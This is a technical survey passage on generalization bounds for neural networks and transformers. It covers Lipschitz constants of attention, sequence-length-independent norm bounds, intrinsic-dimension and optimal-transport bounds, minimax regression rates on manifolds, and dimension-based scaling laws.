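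*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim et al., 2020) proves that dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs are unbounded. When one token is at zero, some derivatives of the output grow in proportion to the variance of the other tokens, which has no upper limit. Making the weights smaller does not prevent this growth unless Q is zero. The product of spectral norms therefore does not bound the Lipschitz constant of a transformer with unbounded inputs.

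Attention has a Lipschitz constant on any bounded set. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the known bounds on this constant grow with both the size of the inputs and the sequence length. Length matters because one token can influence many outputs. If all T tokens attend only to the same token, moving that token by t moves every output by t, so the total change has Euclidean length t√T.

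*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting inputs to a bounded set is not a significant limitation in practice, since any finite set of possible inputs is bounded. Bounded inputs guarantee that a Lipschitz constant exists, but it can still be large. The stretching in the example grows with the square of the vector's length, which is 1,024 for a vector with 1,024 coordinates after RMSNorm with scales of 1.

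Another option is to change the attention formula. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) describes how Kim and colleagues obtained a uniform Lipschitz bound on unbounded inputs by basing the scores on the negative squared distance between tokens. Distant tokens then get almost no weight. This bound does not cover the dot-product attention of standard transformers.

### Do transformer bounds grow with sequence length?

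The number of weights in an attention layer does not depend on the sequence length T, so one might hope for a bound that doesn't either. Edelman and colleagues' 2022 norm-based bound grows with the logarithm of T. *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Trauger and Tewari, 2023) removed this dependence.

The proof measures a change in the sequence by the largest distance any token moves, not by the total over all tokens. Suppose every token's vector has length at most 1 and no token moves by more than t. With the softmax weights fixed, each average moves by at most t. The weights also change, because they depend on the scores. Each score involves two tokens, so it changes by at most 2qt, where q is the spectral norm of Q. The absolute changes in the softmax weights sum to at most twice the largest change in a score, or 4qt. Each average therefore moves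 by at most (1 + 4q)t, whatever the length of the sequence.

The remaining dependence on T came from the cover. The earlier proof covers a matrix's outputs on a given set of vectors, and the logarithm of the list's length contains the logarithm of their number, which is nT when a layer processes every token. Trauger and Tewari cover the matrix itself. If the absolute values of its w² entries sum to at most A, Maurey's argument gives a list that works for every input of length at most B, with a logarithm of at most

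(A²B²/t²) · ln(2w² + 1).

For one layer, the resulting bound falls as 1/√n, up to logarithms, and grows in proportion to the number of attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer. The bound also applies to predicting a masked word, a standard way of training language models, but with an extra factor of √K for a vocabulary of K words, which is about 173 for 30,000 words.

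The numerical gain from removing T is modest, since ln T only triples between T = 100 and T = 1,000,000. The sum of absolute entries can increase the bound by far more. For a 1,024 × 1,024 orthogonal matrix whose entries all have absolute value 1/32, this sum is 32,768, although the spectral norm is 1.

Depth is a bigger problem. With several layers, the bound contains the product of

c · v · (1 + 4q)

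over all layers after the first, where v and c are the spectral norms of the value matrix and of the matrix that follows it. If all three norms are 1, each layer contributes a factor of 5. Twelve layers give 5¹¹, or about 49 million, and the required number of examples grows with the square of that.

Trauger and Tewari tested the prediction about sequence length on an artificial task. The input is a sequence of zeros and ones, and the label is the majority value at nine fixed positions. They trained one attention layer with two heads on 300 examples, for lengths T from 20 to 200, with five runs per length. Neither the worst generalization gap nor the largest sum of absolute weights showed a trend with length. This agrees with the theorem, but a bound with the square root of ln T would grow by only a third over this range, and the experiment could barely distinguish such growth from none.

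In *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) seek a faster rate for a similar class, again with a bound that does not involve T. They bound the excess risk, the trained network's expected loss minus the lowest achievable one, and state that it falls as 1/n. The norm-based version of this result appears to contain an error. Their general theorem requires the logarithm of the covering number. Trauger and Tewari bound that logarithm by an expression of the form K/t², but the norm-based theorem uses the logarithm of K/t² instead. With K/t² itself, the bound is of order K/(nt²) + t, and the best choice of t gives a rate of only n^(−1/3). The rank-based version does not have this problem, but it takes its covering number as an assumption.

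Without limits on the weights, some dependence on the input length T is unavoidable. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that the VC dimension of transformers with L layers and N weights is at most of order L · N · ln(TN), with a nearly matching lower bound of order L · N · ln(TN/L). The number of weights therefore matters much more than the input length. With 100 million weights, going from 1,000 tokens to a million raises the upper bound by about 27%.

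All these results assume that new sequences come from the same distribution as the training sequences, lengths included. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) also considers sequences longer than those used in training. It studies transformers that round every number to a fixed finite set, and the number of training sequences it requires grows with the number of weights. The training sequences must also be long enough to reveal all the relevant behaviour. If the maximum training length only just reaches the theoretical threshold C, the required number of sequences grows by a factor of s^C, where s is the number of different tokens. For s = 2 and C = 20, this factor is about a million, but it falls to about 2 if the maximum length is 40.

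| Result | What dominates the bound | Effect of sequence length | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauger and Tewari | norms, multiplied across layers | none | no residual connections, projection instead of normalization |
| Li, Hu and colleagues | norms or ranks | none | no residual connections |
| Yang and colleagues | number of weights times depth | logarithmic | no norm limits required |
| Henry and colleagues | number of weights | training length must reach a threshold | fixed precision, no position information, no normalization |

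The two norm-based results in the table do not cover standard transformers, which have a shortcut around each attention layer. The projection in Trauger and Tewari's class also differs from RMSNorm. It shortens vectors longer than 1 and leaves others unchanged, so it never increases the distance between two vectors, whereas RMSNorm can. The analysis by Cheng and colleagues allows both shortcuts and normalization, but it depends on the number of weights and requires normalization after each sum, while many language models normalize inside the branch. Adding a shortcut to Trauger and Tewari's argument, with the projection kept, would raise the factor per layer from 5 to 6 when all the norms are 1. For twelve layers, the product of these factors would grow from 49 million to about 363 million.

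## Combining the product of norms with the dimension of the data

The bounds described so far use the length of the inputs but not the shape of the set they fill. A second approach uses the intrinsic dimension d of that set. If d is low for real inputs, a moderate sample can place a training example near most new inputs. If the network's output also changes slowly with its input, its output on a new input will be close to its output on the nearest training example, so its error on new data can't be far above its training error.

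The product of spectral norms S limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, and the data dimension d determines how close a new input is likely to be to the nearest training example. For n examples spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube of side 1, the typical distance to the nearest example is of order n^(−1/d). With 50,000 examples, n^(−1/d) is about 0.004 for d = 2 and 0.34 for d = 10.

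### The distance to the decision boundary

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, ask how far an input has to move before the network changes its label. Suppose a training example has margin γ. The label changes only when another score catches up with the correct one, and the shortest way there lowers the correct score by γ/2 and raises the other by γ/2. The vector of scores therefore moves by at least γ/√2. The network stretches distances by at most S, so the distance r from the example to the decision boundary satisfies

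r ≥ γ/(√2 · S).

The constant in the paper is twice as large, but this does not affect the rates below.

The next step covers the data. A regular d-dimensional surface needs at most (C/ρ)^d balls of radius ρ, where C depends on the surface's size and shape. With ρ = r/2, two points in the same ball are at most r apart. Splitting each ball by true label gives K · (2C/r)^d cells for K classes. If every training example is at least r from the decision boundary, the network labels all of a cell correctly as soon as the cell contains one training example. The gap is then at most the total mismatch between each cell's share of the sample and its share of the population. A standard inequality limits this mismatch and gives

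gap ≤ √(2 ln 2 · K · (2C/r)^d / n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

The cells depend on the network only through r, so if r is fixed in advance, the result also holds for a network trained on the sample.

Substituting the lower limit on r shows that n must grow in proportion to (S/γ)^d, whereas the spectral bounds of 2017 require n to grow as (S/γ)². If d = 10, doubling S multiplies the required number of examples by 1,024 instead of 4. For 20 layers, each of spectral norm 1.5, S² is about 11 million and S¹⁰ is about 10³⁵.

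In return, the bound has no separate factor for depth or width. For the ten orthogonal layers of width 1,000, S is 1 and the spectral bounds need about 10⁹ examples even without their constants. With C = γ = 1 and ten classes, the first term of the covering bound falls below 1 at about 450,000 examples for d = 10, but at 15 billion for d = 20. The covering bound loses its advantage over the spectral bounds at around d = 17.

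The bound also depends on the labels. If two training images at distance t have different labels, the decision boundary passes between them, so at least one image is within t/2 of the boundary. Random labels often differ between near neighbours, which reduces r and increases the bound.

S is only a crude guide to r. Sokolić and colleagues prove the same result with S replaced by the largest norm of the network's Jacobian near the training examples. They then trained networks with two to five layers and widths from 784 to 4,704 on 5,000 MNIST images, keeping every row of the weight matrices at length 1. Nearly all the networks reached 100% training accuracy, and test accuracy rose with depth and width. Every spectral norm was above 1, so S grew with depth, and the bound based on it wrongly predicted that deeper networks would do worse. The largest Jacobian norm at the training images fell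 with depth and width, which fits the results better. But at the test images it rose with depth, and the theorem requires a limit on the norm throughout the neighbourhood of each training image, not just at the image itself.

Penalizing the Jacobian during training improved test accuracy. With 1,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network reached 96.03% with this penalty and 94.00% with weight decay. With 50,000 images, the gap was smaller, at 99.35% and 99.10%.

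### The transport bound

A different derivation avoids the cells. Picture the sample as n piles of sand, each with 1/n of the total mass, and the population as a layer of sand spread over all possible inputs. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one into the other. If a function h has Lipschitz constant Λ, moving a grain by a distance t changes the value of h there by at most Λt. Averaging over all the grains gives

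mean of h on new data − mean of h on the sample ≤ Λ · W₁.

Now let h be the ramp loss on the images of one class. The margin is a difference of two scores, so it changes at most √2 · S times as fast as the input, and the ramp divides by γ. Therefore

gap ≤ √2 · (S/γ) · W₁.

By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, W₁ equals the largest gap of any function with Lipschitz constant 1. The inequality is thus a form of uniform convergence, and it holds however the network depends on the sample. It therefore holds even with the Lipschitz constant of the finished network. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) points out that this constant can be measured after training.

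How fast does W₁ fall? *Wasserstein Stability and Free Boundaries in Measure-Parameterized Bilevel Obstacle Problems* (2026) uses a standard argument that works scale by scale. Suppose the data fill a d-dimensional cube evenly, and divide it into 2^(dj) cells of side 2^(−j). By chance, some cells have too many examples and others too few. The mismatches add up to about √(2^(dj)/n), and the mass has to travel about 2^(−j) to correct them, so the cost at this scale is about

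2^(−j) · √(2^(dj)/n) = 2^(j(d/2 − 1))/√n.

For d = 1, each scale's contribution to the total shrinks as the scale gets finer, and the total is of order n^(−1/2). For d = 2, every scale contributes equally, which adds a logarithmic factor. For d ≥ 3, the finest scale dominates. Stopping at cells of side n^(−1/d), which hold about one example each, gives a total of order n^(−1/d).

*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) lists the same three rates, with a factor of √(ln(1 + n)) for d = 2. If the data lie on a regular surface in the D-dimensional input space, d is the dimension of the surface, and D does not affect the rate.

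| Dimension d | Order of W₁ | Value for n = 50,000 | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 0.004 | 4 times as much |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 0.027 | 8 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 0.34 | 1,024 times |
| 20 | n^(−1/20) | 0.58 | about a million times |
| 3,072 (all CIFAR-10 coordinates) | n^(−1/3,072) | 0.996 | about 10⁹²⁵ times |

For d = 10, halving the bound from its value at 50,000 images would take 51 million.

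No proof can improve the exponent for Lipschitz functions in general, so faster rates require more smoothness than a Lipschitz constant provides. For example, the distance from an input to the nearest training example is a function with Lipschitz constant 1 that is zero on the whole sample. But n balls of radius t fill at most about n · t^d of the cube, so the function averages about n^(−1/d) on new inputs.

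With r fixed, the covering bound falls as n^(−1/2) but contains S^(d/2). The transport bound falls as n^(−1/d) but contains S only to the first power. Even so, both require n to grow in proportion to (S/γ)^d to stay at a given level.

### How low is the dimension of real data?

Most estimates of d come from distances between neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of examples within a small distance t of a point grows as t^d. If doubling t raises the count from 5 to 40, the estimate is d = 3.

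In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied such estimators to common image datasets and found dimensions much lower than the number of pixels. They checked the estimators on images from generative networks, where they could control the true dimension. They also found that networks learn lower-dimensional datasets more easily and generalize better on them.

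This supports the idea that dimension matters, but a dimension that is low relative to the number of pixels can still be too high for the transport bound to be useful. If the dimension were 30, about 1% of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, halving the bound would take a billion times as much data.

### A bound for learned embeddings

A network's hidden layers may represent the data in fewer dimensions than the input does. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, apply the transport argument to embeddings, the vectors that a layer outputs. Their theorem splits a network after layer k and uses

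- d_k, the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings,
- Δ_k, the largest distance between two embeddings,
- Λ_k, a sensitivity that combines the Lipschitz constant of the remaining layers with that of the best possible predictor from the embedding,
- η_k, the average distance between the true label and the best possible prediction.

For any ε > 0 and all sufficiently large n, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of a fixed network is at most the smallest value over all layers k of

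Λ_k · (C_k · n^(−1/(d_k + ε)) + Δ_k · √(ln(2(L+1)/δ)/(2n))) + M · (2η_k + √(2 ln(2(L+1)/δ)/n)),

where C_k is a constant that depends on the embeddings and M limits how fast the loss changes with the label. The theorem assumes that the embeddings are bounded, that the remaining layers and the best predictor are Lipschitz near the data, and that the loss has bounded gradients.

The term with η_k does not shrink as n grows. It arises because the proof replaces each label with the best possible prediction, which varies smoothly with the embedding. If there are two classes and the best predictor always assigns 95% probability to one of them, then η_k is 0.19 and the bound never falls below 0.38 · M.

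No layers follow the final one, so the network's own Lipschitz constant in Λ_k is 1 there. Yu and colleagues conclude that architectural sensitivity disappears at this layer, and that this explains why the final layer's dimension often predicts generalization. But the weights still affect the bound, because doubling the last weight matrix doubles all distances between the outputs, which doubles C_k and Δ_k.

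Yu and colleagues tested the theory in four settings and plotted the resulting correlations. In the first, they used autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it, on MNIST with codes of 16 to 512 coordinates. With the dimension held fixed, the Wasserstein distance fell roughly as a power of n for samples of 100 up to at most 1,500, as the theory predicts. With n held fixed, the distance grew roughly exponentially with the measured dimension. They describe this growth as predicted too, but n^(−1/d) levels off as d grows. For n = 1,000 it is 0.50 at d = 10, 0.71 at d = 20 and 0.84 at d = 40. To account for exponential growth, the constant C_k would have to grow as well, which could happen if longer codes spread over larger distances.

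The second test used five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Counting each class in each network as one data point gave 50 points for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100. Classes with higher-dimensional final embeddings had larger generalization gaps. However, the same classes recur in all five networks, and a class with very varied images could have both a high dimension and a large gap in every network.

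The estimates also depend on the number of neighbours used. The correlation became stronger as this number approached the number of images per class, 500 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. The number of directions in which the data vary at small distances determines the rate in the theorem, but an estimate from nearly all the images in a class reflects the overall spread of the class more than it reflects this number.

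For the third test, Yu and colleagues used ten ConvNeXt image networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 82.88% to 88.62%, and twelve language models, with accuracies from 60.0% to 91.5% on MNLI, a benchmark of logical relations between sentences. Lower dimension was associated with higher test accuracy. They had no access to the training data, so they compared dimension with test accuracy rather than with the generalization gap.

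In the last test, which combined dimension with norms, Yu and colleagues narrowed the third layer of a six-layer network from 100 neurons to 10. The main text gives the dataset as CIFAR-10, but the appendix gives it as MNIST. The embedding dimension fell, but the product of spectral norms rose, especially at small widths, and the generalization gap did not fall consistently. This result is compatible with a trade-off between the two factors, though it does not test the exponent. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the constants may be loose, and they do not compute the bound for any network.

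### A fixed model does not need the dimension

If "fixed" in the theorem means that the network was chosen without looking at the n examples, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then Hoeffding's limit of 0.007 for 50,000 examples applies, whatever the dimension, the norms or the noise in the labels. Yu and colleagues define dimension so that d_k is at least 2, so the rate in the embedding bound, n^(−1/(d_k + ε)), always falls more slowly than Hoeffding's n^(−1/2). For d_k = 10 and 50,000 examples, n^(−1/(d_k + ε)) is at least 0.34. A low embedding dimension cannot explain why such a network has a small gap, because every network fixed in this sense has a small gap, whatever its embedding dimension.

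If the network instead learned from the n examples, the training embeddings are no longer independent draws from the distribution of embeddings, because training can arrange them. In an extreme case, the network could map each training image to a tight cluster for its class and scatter all other images. Yu and colleagues recognize this problem and measure dimensions and distances on held-out images. The theorem then limits the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on held-out data, but the ResNet experiments measure the gap to the training loss, which the theorem does not cover.

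Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, treat both cases for the same networks. If the sample used to measure the error is independent of training, the average size of the gap is at most

2 · (1 + average product of the two Frobenius norms)/√n.

The product of norms appears in the bound only because the loss may be unbounded. When the network may depend on the sample, the proof uses the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population, which brings in the dimension of the data. The rate becomes n^(−1/(d_in + d_out)), where d_in and d_out are the numbers of input and output coordinates. For MNIST the exponent is −1/794, so halving the bound takes 2⁷⁹⁴ times as much data.

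A bound of this kind is valid at the input layer, since training does not change the inputs. At a hidden layer, it must account for how training changes the embeddings. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (He, Yu and Goldfeld, 2024) does this by measuring the distance, with the trained weights held fixed, between the distribution of a training example's embedding and label and that of a new example's. It multiplies this distance by the product of the later layers' spectral norms, or by 1 if that is larger, and takes the layer with the smallest result. The distance is zero for an example that training ignores. *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) extends the approach to networks that learn several tasks in turn. However, a low embedding dimension does not imply that this distance is small, because it is not the distance between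 a sample and its population.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) divide the input space into regions and claim a bound that holds even if the model depends on the sample. They say the bound falls as n^(−1/4) for suitable regions. A lookup table that stores the training labels and answers wrongly everywhere else is a counterexample. Its training error is 0 and, for continuously distributed inputs, its error on new data is 1 at every n. The central step of the proof treats the model as fixed while averaging over samples, so the paper's numerical guarantees for models trained on the sample lack a valid proof.

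### What the dimension term can explain

The exponent 1/d describes the worst Lipschitz function, such as the distance to the nearest training example. Because of this exponent, a limit on the Lipschitz constant alone gives a weak guarantee for high-dimensional data, and the guarantee improves when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. A trained network may behave far better than the worst function, but the term with this exponent does not explain why.

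*Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues, 2021) fixes the early layers and takes the worst case only over the classifier on top, which may depend on the sample. Its bound replaces the Rademacher complexity with the average Wasserstein distance between two independent samples of features from the same class, multiplied by the classifier's Lipschitz constant and divided by γ. The dimension of the features matters here because the bound holds for all classifiers on top at once. The bound requires early layers that do not depend on the sample, but in practice both parts are usually trained on the same data.

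Clustering can make the rate independent of dimension. If the features of a class lie in c balls of radius ρ, the distance between two samples of m examples is at most 24√(c/m), provided m is no larger than c/(2ρ)². For ten balls of radius 0.01, this faster rate holds up to 25,000 examples, where the bound is 0.48. With more examples, the spread within each ball starts to affect the bound. Low-dimensional embeddings may therefore be associated with small generalization gaps partly because training has pulled each class into tight groups.

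Chuang and colleagues trained two wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. The one trained on true labels had a generalization gap of 12.9%, and the one trained on random labels had a gap of 89.7%. The plain margins hardly distinguished the two networks, but the margins divided by the feature distance and an estimated Lipschitz constant did. Measures of this kind also outperformed the baselines on six of eight tasks in a benchmark that ranks networks by their gap. On the task with VGG networks and CIFAR-10, the best one scored 40.92, compared with 5.28 for margins normalized by spectral norms. These results show that the measures rank networks well, but they don't show that the bound is small, because the Lipschitz estimates are not upper bounds. When Chuang and colleagues used the product of spectral norms as the Lipschitz constant, the measures predicted the gap poorly.

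A theorem about trained networks can also depend less strongly on the dimension. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) studies local minima of the squared loss with weight decay. It assumes that the inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface and measures how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes from one input to another. If this gradient has Lipschitz constant G, the covering number contains G^d. But the proof uses the cover only to approximate the gradients by a low-dimensional space, and the complexity in the bound grows as G^(2d/(d+2)) when the other quantities stay fixed. For d = 10, doubling G multiplies the required number of examples by about 3.2 instead of 1,024.

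The theorem relies on a narrower definition of new data, in which the inputs stay the same and only the noise in their labels is new. It therefore covers the fitting of noise but not generalization to unseen inputs. Kharel and colleagues note that their argument does not carry over directly to new inputs.

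## How fast the error can fall with more data on a manifold

The total error of a trained network depends on how well its class can represent the target, as well as on the generalization gap. Statisticians usually study the total error in regression, where each label is the value of an unknown target function f₀ plus random noise. They measure a trained network f by its squared error, the average of (f(x) − f₀(x))² over new inputs. Jiao, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks*, bound its expected value by the sum of three terms:

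- the approximation error, which is the squared error of the best network in the class,
- the statistical error, which is the expected generalization gap of the trained network,
- the optimization error, which is the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum over the class.

A larger class of networks lowers the approximation error but usually raises the estimation error. With the best balance between the two, the total error falls with the sample size n at a rate that depends on the smoothness of the target function and on the dimension d of the manifold, the smooth surface on which the inputs lie.

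### The best possible rate

Let β be the smoothness of the target. Roughly, β = 1 means the target's rate of change is bounded, and β = 2 means the rate of change of its slope is bounded. In a cell of side h, a suitable polynomial approximates the target with an error of about h^β.

A simple method shows where the rate comes from. Cut the manifold into cells of side h and fit a polynomial in each. The squared approximation error is about h^(2β). Each cell contains about n·h^d examples, so the noise in the labels adds about 1/(n·h^d). Smaller cells reduce the first term and increase the second. The two are equal at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), where the squared error is of order

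n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that, for data that fill a d-dimensional region, no method has a better exponent for all targets of smoothness β. The reason is that a target can have a bump of height h^β in every cell, each pointing up or down at random. If h^β is smaller than 1/√(n·h^d), the noise hides the direction of most bumps, and any method gets many of them wrong. Statisticians call the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve the minimax error, and the rate above is the minimax rate.

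| Dimension d | Exponent for β = 2 | n^(−exponent) for n = 50,000 | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.0007 | 2.8 times as much |
| 10 | 2/7 | 0.045 | 11 times |
| 30 | 2/17 | 0.28 | 360 times |
| 3,072 (all CIFAR-10 coordinates) | 1/769 | 0.99 | about 10²³¹ times |

### ReLU networks that reach the rate

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved that sparsely connected deep ReLU networks achieve minimax rates up to logarithmic factors. For a general smooth target on the whole input space, the rate depends on the input dimension D. Three papers from 2019 replaced D in the rate with the data's intrinsic dimension d.

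*Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2019) and *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) both cover the manifold with overlapping patches, describe each patch by d coordinates, and approximate the target in those coordinates. According to Chen and colleagues, Schmidt-Hieber's version requires coordinate maps with about βD/d derivatives, or about 205 for β = 2, D = 3,072 and d = 30. They avoid this condition by projecting each patch onto a tangent plane and adding a subnetwork that determines which patch an input belongs to.

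In *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Nakada and Imaizumi (2019) use the Minkowski dimension, which depends only on how fast the number of small cubes needed to cover the data grows as the cubes shrink. The data therefore need not lie on a smooth surface, and can even lie on a fractal such as the Koch curve, an infinitely jagged line of dimension 1.26. Their network has a small subnetwork for each cube that contains data, so its size depends on the number of these cubes.

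The network has to grow with the sample. Up to constants and further logarithms, Chen and colleagues choose

- a depth proportional to ln n,
- a width of n^(d/(2β+d)),
- n^(d/(2β+d)) · ln n non-zero weights.

For β = 2 and d = 10, ten times as much data requires about five times the width. Going from 50,000 to 500,000 examples increases the depth by only 21%. Nakada and Imaizumi keep the depth fixed as n grows.

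These rates leave out large factors. Chen and colleagues' bound includes ln³ n, which is about 1,270 for 50,000 examples. For d = 10, this factor raises the 0.045 in the table to 57. Even with a leading constant of 1, the bound needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ examples to fall below 1 again. The constants also depend on the input dimension D. Nakada and Imaizumi allow more than 6D layers, and their limit on the number of weights includes a factor of D^d, which is about 10⁸⁴ for D = 1,024 and d = 28.

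The dimension d is uncertain. Nakada and Imaizumi applied three estimators to 30,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The estimates were 37, 13 and 29 for MNIST, and 9, 26 and 28 for CIFAR-10. With β = 2, halving the error on CIFAR-10 would take 9.5 times as much data if d is 9, but 256 times as much if d is 28.

### A norm budget that grows with the sample

These theorems require fewer non-zero weights than examples. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, object that practical networks often have far more, so results of this kind can't fully explain their success. Jiao and colleagues instead limit the size of the weights, using a norm close to Bartlett's from 1998. Each layer contributes the largest sum of absolute weights entering any of its neurons, bias included, or 1 if the layer is hidden and that sum is smaller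 than 1. The product of these values over all layers must be at most K. At fixed depth, the bound of Golowich and colleagues then gives a complexity of order K/√n, whatever the width.

With a fixed K, the generalization gap therefore falls as n^(−1/2). But fixing K also limits what the network can represent. Its Lipschitz constant is at most K, and even some functions with Lipschitz constant 1 need K > 1. For example, |x| needs K = 2, because the network has to add one ReLU for positive inputs and another for negative ones.

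For general targets, Jiao and colleagues build a network from local pieces. Their theorem covers inputs that fill a D-dimensional cube, so its exponents contain D. Dividing each side of the cube into m parts gives m^D cells and an error of about m^(−β). Each local piece has slopes of order m, and the output adds up m^D pieces, so the network needs a budget of order m^(D+1). In terms of K, the error is K^(−β/(D+1)). Squaring it and adding the statistical error gives a bound of order

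K^(−2β/(D+1)) + K · ln n/√n.

The table shows this trade-off for β = 1 and D = 5, without constants and the logarithm.

| Budget K | Approximation error | Statistical error, n = 50,000 | Total, n = 50,000 | Total, n = 5,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 25 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 143 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 4.47 | 4.57 | 0.55 |

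With 50,000 examples, the best budget K is about 25. If K stays at 25, a hundred times as much data reduces the statistical error tenfold, but the total error falls only from 0.45 to 0.35 and can never go below 0.34. Raising K to 143 with that much data lowers the total error to 0.26, although the statistical error is larger than at K = 25.

In general, the best budget is of order n^((D+1)/(2D+4β+2)), and the total squared error is then at most of order

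n^(−β/(D+2β+1)) · ln n.

In the example this is n^(−1/8), so halving the error takes 256 times as much data. The overall rate is slower than n^(−1/2) because the budget has to grow with n. The width also has to grow, here at least in proportion to K^(11/12), but has no upper limit. Nine hidden layers are enough for every n.

Jiao and colleagues also prove that the budget must grow when D is larger than 2β. For β = 1, one of their arguments uses the transport distance, which is the largest gap over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. This distance is of order n^(−1/D), while a budget of K limits the gap of a network to order K√L/√n. Networks with such a small gap cannot approximate every Lipschitz function closely. For general β, the error of the best network at the worst point is at least of order (K√L)^(−2β/(D−2β)) for some targets. This lower bound is still far below the upper bound.

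If the data lie on a flat d-dimensional surface, d can replace D in the rate, because the first weight matrix can project each input onto d coordinates. This projection raises the budget by a factor that does not depend on n. The argument does not extend to a curved manifold, where a proof would need a new approximation result that keeps both the norms and the number of weights small.

### How much of the slow rate comes from the proof

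At the minimax rate in the example, n^(−2/7), halving the error takes only 11 times as much data. For two-layer networks, two papers by the same pair of researchers closed the gap between n^(−1/8) and this rate.

Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks*, showed that a smaller budget is enough to represent a target with a given accuracy, which raises the exponent to 2β/(D+3+2β). In the example, the rate becomes n^(−1/5), so halving the error takes 32 times as much data. This result covers both deep and shallow networks.

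Their paper on over-parameterized networks improved the statistical error. The ordinary Rademacher complexity takes the maximum over the whole class, including networks far from the target. Training is unlikely to return those, because they fit the data badly. The local Rademacher complexity takes the maximum only over functions of typical size at most δ, and the proof applies it to the difference between the trained network and a good approximation of the target. For two-layer networks with budget M, Yang and Zhou bound it by

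δ^(3/(D+3)) · M^(D/(D+3)) / √n,

up to constants and logarithms. If δ = M, this is the familiar M/√n. In the example, the proof takes M of order n^(3/7), for which M/√n is n^(−1/14), or 0.46 with 50,000 examples. With δ = n^(−1/7), the local version is n^(−2/7), or 0.045, which matches the minimax rate.

The budget M in this theorem limits the sum, over all neurons, of the length of the incoming weight vector times the absolute value of the outgoing weight. Penalizing this sum has essentially the same effect as weight decay, by the same rescaling argument that Neyshabur and colleagues applied to whole layers in 2015. Yang and Zhou prove that the penalized version also reaches the minimax rate, with no upper limit on the width, provided that the penalty strength is suitable and β < (D+3)/2, where D is again the input dimension.

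### A prediction for model size

In practice, the test loss of large networks often falls as a power of the number of weights N, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) propose that the data's intrinsic dimension determines the exponent. They assume unlimited data, so the statistical error disappears and only the approximation error remains.

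A ReLU network is piecewise linear. If N weights divide a d-dimensional manifold into about N regions, each region has a side of about N^(−1/d). A linear function matches a smooth target on such a region with an error proportional to the square of the side, and the loss squares this error again. The loss therefore falls as

N^(−4/d).

If β = 2, this agrees with Nakada and Imaizumi's approximation result, which gives a squared error of N^(−2β/d). The error could fall faster for targets that are smoother or have a simple structure, so Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent and expect the exponent to equal it for generic targets. They also predict that the architecture matters only through d. This prediction is hard to refute because they measure d in the trained network's activations, and a different architecture could produce a different d.

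Their cleanest test used randomly initialized "teacher" networks that depended on 2 to 19 input features. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate each teacher, with fresh data at every step. They then fitted the exponent α at which the loss falls with network size, and estimated the dimension d from distances between activations in the last hidden layer. Throughout, 4/α was close to d. When they replaced the squared loss with the p-th power of the error, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, as the argument predicts.

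For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, 4/α also matched d well, although these networks overfitted even at the smallest sizes. The power laws on MNIST and two other image datasets were less clear. For GPT-type language models, the prediction α = 4/d was far off. The known exponent of 0.076 corresponds to a dimension of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a model with 117 million weights. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights with an exponent of 0.076, and almost six million times as many with an exponent of 4/90. The measured dimension is also uncertain, because the estimators become less reliable above a dimension of about 20. Activations from a single passage of text gave a dimension of only about 7.

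Scaling with data fits the theory less well. With noisy labels and β = 2, the minimax exponent for n is 4/(4+d), which is smaller than 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan note that measured exponents for dataset size are usually slightly larger than those for model size. This may be because noise matters little in these tasks. Without noise, a method can interpolate between neighbouring examples, which are about n^(−1/d) apart, so the squared error also falls as n^(−4/d).

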